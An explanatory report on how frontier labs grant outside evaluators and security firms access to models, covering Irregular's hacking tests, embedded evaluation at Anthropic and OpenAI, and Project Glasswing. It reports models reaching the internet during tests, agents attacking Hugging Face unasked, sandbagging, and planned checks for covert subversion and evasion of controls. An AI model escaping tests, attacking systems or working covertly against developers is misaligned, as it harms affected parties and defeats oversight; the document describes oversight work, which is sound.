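# Trusted-partner arrangements between AI security firms and frontier labs, and their governance risks

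## What are trusted-partner arrangements, and who takes part in them?

Under a trusted-partner arrangement, a frontier lab agrees to let an outside organisation examine models, systems or staff that the public cannot reach. Frontier labs train the most capable general AI models; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The outside organisation, or trusted partner, usually works on a pre-release model, one not yet available to the public. It signs a confidentiality agreement, tests the model for some days or weeks and reports to the lab, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. The lab then publishes some of the results in a system card, a document released with the model that covers its abilities, risks and test results.

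Most partners are evaluators, organisations that measure a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards (the filters and monitors that block dangerous uses of a released model). Many also do red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Few organisations get a trusted partner's level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user.

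Tests of hacking ability take place in a test environment, a set of computers and simulated networks that should have no connection to real systems. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the open internet during tests involving the Israeli security firm Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Trusted-partner arrangements, which few people outside the field had heard of, were then publicly debated.

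### Why labs let outsiders in

Labs test their own models and know them better than outsiders can, but the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch date holds. Labs can't solve this by publishing everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. A trusted partner can see the confidential material and publish only its conclusions. The public then has to trust the partner instead of the lab, which is an improvement only if the partner is competent and free to disagree.

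The labs give three reasons for outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Google DeepMind is among the Forum's founders, and the document describes practices that members use or have considered. First, an outsider can confirm a lab's results by repeating its tests or checking that they measure what they should. A test of knowledge about pathogens, for instance, may measure general microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. Second, an outsider can bring independent methods, so that a conclusion about safety does not rest on one team's approach. Third, an outsider can supply expertise the lab lacks, such as that of a biosecurity specialist or an experienced hacker.

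OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains an example of each. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big labs could repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the method and the evidence, including transcripts (full records of what a model wrote and did during a test run). It changed the procedure after their comments. For GPT-5, outside teams designed and ran tests of hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work. A panel of specialists also tried biological scenarios on GPT-5 and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, and how much it would help a novice.

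All three reasons concern the quality of the lab's own risk assessment. The Forum leaves auditing and regulatory compliance outside its scope, and it recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate". By contrast, Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to produce findings that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can rely on even if they distrust the company.

### Why testers get a model without its safeguards

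If a tester asks a finished model for help breaking into a network and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards held against that wording, but not whether the model could have done the job. The Frontier Model Forum notes that training a model to refuse often changes it only superficially and leaves the harmful abilities within reach of a persistent user. A lab that tested the model only with its safeguards on could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker might get out of it.

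Labs therefore often switch the safeguards off for testing. The extreme case is a "helpful-only" model, which a lab trains to answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI gave its models, both with and without safeguards, to organisations that test for hacking and biological risks. Results from the version without safeguards show what the model can do, and comparing the two versions shows how much the safeguards block. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. Testers may be able to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, only by reading this reasoning.

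Red-teaming the safeguards themselves, by contrast, requires a model with its protections in place. But whenever the protections are off, the partner temporarily has access to a more dangerous system than most customers will ever get. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to show that they can keep such access secure before they receive it.

### The four kinds of partner

Commercial security firms test AI models for hacking ability or protect them from attack. Irregular, which Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before launch and has also worked with Google DeepMind. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists two more firms, Dreadnode and Vaultis, among the outside experts who test Google DeepMind's models, including Gemini 3. This work grew out of penetration testing,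 in which a company pays outsiders to break into its own systems. A good penetration tester looks for small weaknesses and chains them together rather than working through a checklist, and labs broadly want to know whether a model could do the same.

Non-profits and public-benefit companies (businesses whose charters commit them to a public purpose as well as profit) mostly specialise by type of risk. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. SecureBio tests models' knowledge relevant to biological weapons, partly through the Virology Capabilities Test. Transluce is a research non-profit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group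 for such organisations. He told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

Consultancies are new to this work inside the labs. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a firm of about 799,000 people, to place evaluators in Anthropic's offices. Faculty, an AI company Accenture acquired, leads the work. According to Accenture, Faculty had already tested models for some of the leading labs, and it developed an early warning system for Britain's National Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) cites Accenture's understanding of how large organisations use AI in practice, which a small research group is unlikely to have.

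The government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. Their first joint pre-release test was of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they published the results in November 2024, after the model's release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of non-expert hacking tasks and 36% of apprentice-level ones, and that testers got it to give answers its safeguards should have prevented. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the two institutes have since found problems that developers fixed before release.

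A government institute does not need a lab's money, and it may have classified knowledge that no company can get by hiring. It still needs the lab's consent, because the agreements are voluntary, and it also has to deal with politics. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that a legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon might complicate any evaluation agreement between the company and the Commerce Department.

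### Commissioned tests, embedded evaluations and audits

News reports often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, although evaluators vary a good deal in their independence. In a commissioned test, a lab asks an outside organisation to examine a particular model, with a scope and deadline the lab has agreed to. An embedded evaluator has staff working inside the lab, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic says these staff can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who make them.

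An independent audit is a formal check against a stated standard by a body with no financial, business or personal ties to the lab. Brundage and colleagues split this work into verification and evaluation. Verification establishes whether a specific claim is true, such as a lab's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Audits as they define them include both, and cover the company's security and decision-making as well as its models. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The last row of the table therefore describes a proposal.

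| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned test | The lab | The lab offers money or free use of its models; some evaluators decline | The evaluator, once the lab has reviewed and approved the text |
| Embedded evaluation | The lab | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR uses its own funds | METR, without approval but subject to redactions; partners with less access may need approval |
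| Independent audit (proposed) | The lab, under standard terms that stop it from shopping for a lenient auditor | Unsettled; the aim is to make auditors less dependent on the lab's money | The auditor and the lab, in a summary or redacted form; the full report goes to the board and sometimes to a regulator |

The first row follows the contract terms OpenAI published in November 2025, which also rule out any payment that depends on the result. On embedded evaluation, AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports who pays, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* covers the rights to publish. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions from METR, which remove confidential passages from a report before publication. METR may object to the redactions in public without revealing what they hide.

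In both kinds of arrangement that labs use, the lab chooses its own evaluator. Companies commonly choose their financial auditors too, so this does not by itself make the work worthless. But financial auditors answer to professional standards and to regulators who can punish them, and AI evaluators have had neither. That has begun to change, with Illinois requiring annual audits of large developers from 2028.

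### From informal pilots to signed agreements

Before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. METR later said that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, and said it had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Google DeepMind has worked with the UK government's institute since November 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements with the institute's American counterpart in 2024. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic using internal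 documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, far more access than it had in 2023. That December, Google DeepMind and the UK institute signed a memorandum that extended their work from testing to joint research. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September 2026, and on 29 September executives of six companies signed a White House document containing a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. By 15 October, six METR employees had equipment and office space at Anthropic.

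### Three questions of governance

Partners in 2026 see much more than they did in 2023, and more of the terms are in writing, but the labs still set most of those terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that labs largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. It concludes that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

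Access terms cover how much a partner may see of a model, its documentation and its staff, for how long, and with what protection against leaks and accidents. Time is often the most limited part. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

Another is conflict of interest, meaning a financial, business or personal tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour the lab it assesses. A fee from the lab is the obvious example. An evaluator that takes no fee may still need the lab's permission to test the next model, and a harsh report could put that permission at risk.

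The last is information-sharing, which covers what a partner may publish and who has to tell whom when a test goes wrong. A testing firm with several lab clients may learn from one of them about a fault that affects the others. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic notified Irregular of the problem, and Meta learned of its own case from Irregular.

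## How does a security firm test a model before its release?

Irregular, the firm that ran those tests, has published enough about its methods for an outsider to follow a commissioned test from start to finish. Its two founders are Lahav, a former AI researcher, and Nevo, a mathematician who had worked at Google. The company operates from Tel Aviv and has roughly 45 employees, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. In September 2025 it announced $80 million of funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025, TechCrunch) reported a valuation of $450 million, citing a source close to the deal. Irregular's own announcement, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, puts annual revenue only in the "millions", so the investors were paying mainly for expected growth.

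Irregular's known clients are few but large. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hired the firm to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. Meta has also used Irregular, and CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* mentions contracts with governments.

### From a threat to a simulated company

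Irregular begins with a threat, meaning a particular kind of attacker with a particular goal. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data they have no right to see from the production database, the live database the business runs on. Irregular and its lab clients had identified this as an important risk. The test was meant to show whether a model could help such an employee.

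Engineers then build a simulated network for the company, put the target database inside it and invent a company name, which they normally check against real businesses and websites. They also break the attack into steps. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys (files that work like passwords), learn how the target is set up, take out the data and try to avoid detection. Its instructions contain the company's name and the internal addresses where it should find the target.

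The firm chooses whether to connect the test network to the internet. Irregular argues that a test without internet access can be much less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. But a connection also gives the model a way out of the test environment, and the 2026 incidents began with a connection that Irregular had left open by mistake.

In FrontierCyber, Irregular's newest test suite, the model attacks real commercial software and hardware rather than an invented company. The testers don't plant a flaw or tell the model where to look. They give it a goal they can verify, such as running its own code on a machine that should not allow it. To succeed, the model may have to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. These tests come closer to what a real attacker does, but the testers can't know in advance how hard a challenge is or whether it has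 a solution.

### Thousands of runs and a baseline

At the start of a typical test, Irregular tells the model that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever it takes to reach the goal, so that caution does not hide its abilities. According to The Indian Express, some of the goals are impossible, and the firm then scores the techniques the model tries.

Before a release, Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations with different settings. It needs so many because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Irregular reports how many challenges the model solved at least once and its average success rate. An attacker who can keep trying cares mostly about the first number, while the average success rate matters to an attacker who gets only one chance before the defenders notice.

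The runs always include a baseline, usually an older model, because the tests change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. When Irregular tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, the suite had 226 challenges, of which GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. Astra's success rate was therefore about two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same test, but would look roughly four times as high if compared with the older figure.

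### How hard was the challenge?

The number of challenges a model solves means little unless the reader knows how hard they were, so Irregular rates their difficulty with a framework called SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits). The rating doesn't depend on who is trying to solve the challenge. According to *Introducing SOLVE*, a rater who already knows the solution gives separate scores from 0 to 10 for how hard the code is to analyse, how well hidden the flaw is, how difficult it is to write an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw) and how much specialist knowledge the job takes. A formula combines these scores into a total close to the highest one. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve a challenge rated below 4, while challenges rated 9 or above usually require top researchers.

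Irregular compared its ratings with the results of 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition. The ratings accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in how long the first team took, both measured on a logarithmic scale. That is a good fit, but the sample was small, and Irregular chose and rated the challenges itself. The contestants were also human, and Irregular concedes that what is hard for a person may differ from what is hard for a model.

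SOLVE covers single challenges. For whole attacks such as the insider scenario, Irregular has developed an extension, which Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out. The authors of a scenario divide it into steps and rate each step for five abilities: finding flaws, writing exploits, reconnaissance, staying hidden and social engineering (deceiving people to get access). If the five scores are c₁ to c₅, the difficulty of the step is

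ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

An ability that the step doesn't require scores 0 and contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum, and subtracting 4 cancels these contributions. Each point on the scale represents a roughly exponential rise in difficulty, so the hardest ability largely determines the step's score. A step with 3.0 for writing exploits and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2. A similar formula combines the step scores into a scenario score, and one fifth of a separate score for planning and coordination is then added.

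Irregular's worked example is a ten-step espionage operation modelled on the methods of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scores 3.4, within a newcomer's range, but the whole operation scores 5.4. Planning accounts for about 0.8 of the difference, and most of the rest comes from having to complete ten steps in a row.

Irregular's scenario writers set these scores before any model attempts the scenario, and a colleague has to review them. Irregular therefore can't quietly relabel a challenge as easier or harder after seeing a result. But the writers and the reviewer all work for Irregular, which also runs the test, and the firm calls the scale subjective.

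FrontierCyber needs a different method because nobody can use SOLVE to rate an unknown flaw. Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge and adjusts its estimate after seeing how models perform.

### What 48 to 72 hours leave time to check

Irregular says its evaluations typically take about 48 to 72 hours. The Indian Express gives a wider range, from days to weeks, depending on the model and the type of test. The shorter time is feasible because the engineers build and rate the scenarios before the model arrives, and they can check fairly quickly whether a run reached its goal. Two or three days are then enough to run the simulations, count the successes and compare them with the baseline.

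Seventy-two hours is not enough time to read what happened in every run. A single run can last for hundreds of turns, in each of which the model acts and sees the result. One person reading 3,000 runs in that time, without sleeping, would have less than a minute and a half for each. Irregular accepts that manual review can't cover the volume. Automatic monitors don't solve the problem either, because the model is supposed to behave like an attacker and most monitors flag nearly everything it does. In 2026, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually late in the run. A tight deadline therefore does little harm to an estimate of the average success rate, but it makes a rare and serious event easy to miss.

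It also leaves little time for long attacks. In a test by OpenAI's own experts, Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke into a browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. A tester with 48 hours would have had seven left to repeat the result or find its cause, and might not have noticed the missing protections.

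A test also covers only the version that the tester received. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the model's safeguards. As Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out, the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

### From test result to release decision

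Once it has the scores, Irregular recommends safeguards to the lab. The lab decides which to adopt and writes the summary for its system card. Irregular's results have appeared in OpenAI's system cards since o3 and o4-mini, including GPT-5's. The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because Irregular also published its own account of the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* report results on CyScenarioBench, which consists of long, multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges, which are short tasks that each test one skill.

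| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (baseline) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" (seven challenges) | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
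| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra was clearly the stronger attacker, and Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra was hardly better at evading detection. The total is more informative than the breakdown by difficulty, because the difficulty labels look unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on "Hard" challenges than on "Easy" ones, and Astra did better on "Hard" than on "Medium". Irregular's predictions evidently left out much of what makes a real system difficult for a model.

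OpenAI's summary is accurate but omits two important details from Irregular's account. It lists browsers among the products in which Astra found and exploited zero-days, but doesn't mention that the browser's sandbox was switched off for the test. The sandbox keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary machine. OpenAI also leaves out Irregular's overall judgement that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". The first omission makes Astra look more dangerous and the second makes it look less dangerous, which suggests that OpenAI was condensing the findings more than slanting them. Even so, people who read only the card see only the findings OpenAI chose to include.

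OpenAI used the results to help rate Astra under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

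Irregular's findings would not have justified that rating on their own, since Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target in Irregular's tests. The evidence on hardened systems came from OpenAI's experts, who watched Astra break into a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, explains the rating entirely through the company's own tests and does not mention Irregular. Those tests seem to have decided the rating, although Irregular's work confirmed that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

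OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical, but it must show that its safeguards are strong enough. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations, unnamed in the card, then looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI describes no role at this stage for Irregular, which had helped to establish how dangerous the model was without its safeguards.

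### One firm, several roles

Besides testing models, Irregular wrote the SOLVE framework, which it says leading labs had been using for 18 months by the time SOLVE+ appeared. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* (2025), Anthropic used SOLVE to assess the risks of Claude 4. Irregular also worked with Anthropic on a white paper about confidential inference, a way of running a model so that even the hardware's operator can't read the data passing through it. It wrote a paper with RAND, an American research organisation, on how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also works with the UK government on assessing the hacking abilities of frontier models.

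Attacking models and defending them draw on the same knowledge, so a firm that regularly attacks models probably designs better defences for them. Sequoia, an investor in Irregular, describes the firm as "embedding directly" with the labs and presents this closeness as a selling point. Critics could also cite it as a reason for concern about bias.

The overlap also creates a technical problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute built its advanced hacking tasks with Irregular and another company, Crystal Peak Security. Because Irregular helped design both the institute's tests and its own, a blind spot in its idea of a good hacking task could affect both sets of results. If the institute and Irregular reach the same conclusion about a model, their findings may therefore seem more independent than they are.

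### When partners get the model for their own use

Irregular receives a model to report on it. Labs also give restricted models to companies that want to examine their own software. By April 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided against a general release and set up *Project Glasswing* (2026) so that selected defenders could use the model before attackers had anything like it.

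The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

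Partners were to use the model for defence, including searching for flaws in their own and open-source code and testing their systems with simulated attacks. The organisations that joined in June first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners also agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

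Admission to the programme was valuable. Anthropic says it gave the partners' defenders "a head start", and by early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had about nine weeks to work with a model that rivals outside the programme could not buy. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft gained both as partners and as cloud providers, since participants could also reach the model through their cloud services.

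Excluded companies still benefited when partners fixed flaws in Linux or popular browsers, because everyone who installed the updates was safer. But a bank outside the programme had to find the flaws in its own private code without Mythos. Boursorama's *IA : Anthropic rend son moteur ultra-performant Mythos accessible à l'UE* reports that Brussels feared it would have no chance to prepare for large automated attacks before the model went on sale. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology* describes the combination of scarcity and high prices as a commercial strategy. The flaws were real, which suggests the danger was not just marketing, but a lab can act out of caution and still profit from scarcity.

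South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that the exclusive period ended in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Vetted partners still had an advantage after that. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that labs deliberately keep the products any company can buy a step behind what they know their models can do.

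Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, lets its members use Astra with looser restrictions on security work. One common task is writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is dangerous and helps a company decide what to repair first. According to OpenAI, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. A security company without that access can pay for the same model as a competitor that has it and find that the model refuses most of this work.

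In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Glasswing's members move to the Specialized Access tier.

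## How much can evaluators working inside a lab see?

An evaluator that borrows a model for a few days can find out whether it can break into a network, but learns much less about how the lab trained it, what the lab's own staff use it for, or what the lab's monitors have caught it doing. Albert Ziegler leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a CNBC report, he told CNBC that outside tests can show whether a model has a dangerous ability. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, an evaluator may also need to see the model's instructions, tools and permissions, the security controls around it and the logs of what it has tried to do, and usually only the lab has all of these.

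In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators study such material inside the companies for longer periods. Earlier that year, METR had sent a researcher into each company for about three weeks, according to METR and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### The promise of September 2026

The change began on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been greatly speeding up the development of its own successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, although nobody had asked them to and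 the attack had nothing to do with their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's plan starts with evaluators inside every frontier lab. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and then governments would try to reach a global agreement. The evaluators come first because Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A company that slows down will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and it can't inspect their training runs itself.

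The evaluators Amodei describes would check that a lab keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developers intended. They would do this during training as well as on the finished model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

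Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea on X and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Both men promised "employee-like" access, a phrase with no agreed definition. It would ordinarily mean being able to open many internal documents, read what colleagues write to one another, question almost anyone, and follow up on the answers without asking permission. The agreements the two companies later signed differ most on who can be questioned and whether follow-up requires permission.

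### What METR gets at Anthropic

Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October. It is developing three tiers of access, Reuters reported. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is the only organisation in it.

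SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. SecureBio reviews only one chapter and needs permission to publish, so by that standard it lacks the freedom to publish and probably much of the access. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the current review.

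The six METR employees have much more access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, they work on Anthropic laptops and have office space at the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that their internal tools are comparable to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. That is a more useful standard than "an employee", since a salesperson and a safety researcher at the same company presumably see very different things.

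Anthropic allows and encourages its staff to tell the METR team what they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed a firmer arrangement in which developers would allow private staff interviews, Reuters reported. Privacy matters because an employee who raises doubts about a project may not want a manager to find out.

Anthropic withholds three kinds of information:

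- **Customer data.** Without it, METR will find it harder to study how people actually use and misuse Claude.
- **Legally privileged information**, such as confidential exchanges with lawyers. Companies often call in lawyers after something goes wrong, so this category could include part of the internal account of an incident.
- **Model architecture**, the design of the model itself. Anthropic fears leaks, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the question at stake really requires them.

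The third exclusion is the hardest to judge from outside. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic decides when METR's need is great enough, and METR has to argue for access to a design it has not seen.

The team's work is also hidden from the rest of METR, even from researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the number of people who could leak something, but it means the six team members can't freely discuss a puzzling result with their other colleagues.

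The first large product of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions are frustrating for readers, but they suggest that the access was real, since Anthropic would have little need to hide what competitors could already see.

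METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Anthropic had said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. METR's report shows the limit of that aim, since an evaluator who sees everything the lab sees will still be unsure wherever the lab is.

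### What remained open for Accenture

Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture almost a month before the one with METR. According to Reuters, evaluators from Accenture's Faculty were to follow models through training and release, run evaluations and adversarial tests, and check whether the models behave as intended.

In mid-October, according to Anthropic, its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were still at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, a consultancy with hundreds of thousands of employees, therefore had less access than a team of six from METR, a non-profit. Reuters places SecureBio in the first of the three tiers and METR in the third, but gives no tier for Accenture.

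The same uncertainty affected the whole field. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report from October, lists funding, level of access and reporting structure as questions the labs' pledges left unanswered.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is a research lab that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. OpenAI described the work as a first phase.

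According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Assessors may also talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

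| Assessor | What it examines | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, and researchers OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access and resources that METR and OpenAI agree on, for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed |
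| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss or could do better | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Training runs, in order to monitor them, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, for use with Goodfire's own interpretability platform |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. ITPro and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) give no duration for the other three.

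Apollo's plan is the most detailed, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of it. The team will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, which here means covertly working against their developers.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
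4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. Testing the claim about training incentives shows what an evaluator gains by working inside the lab. Suppose a model finishes a task by getting round a restriction, and the scoring system checks only whether the task is finished. Training then rewards the model for evading a control. An outside tester given the finished model might or might not see the resulting habit, but someone with the training data and the records of what OpenAI changed during training can look for the cause.

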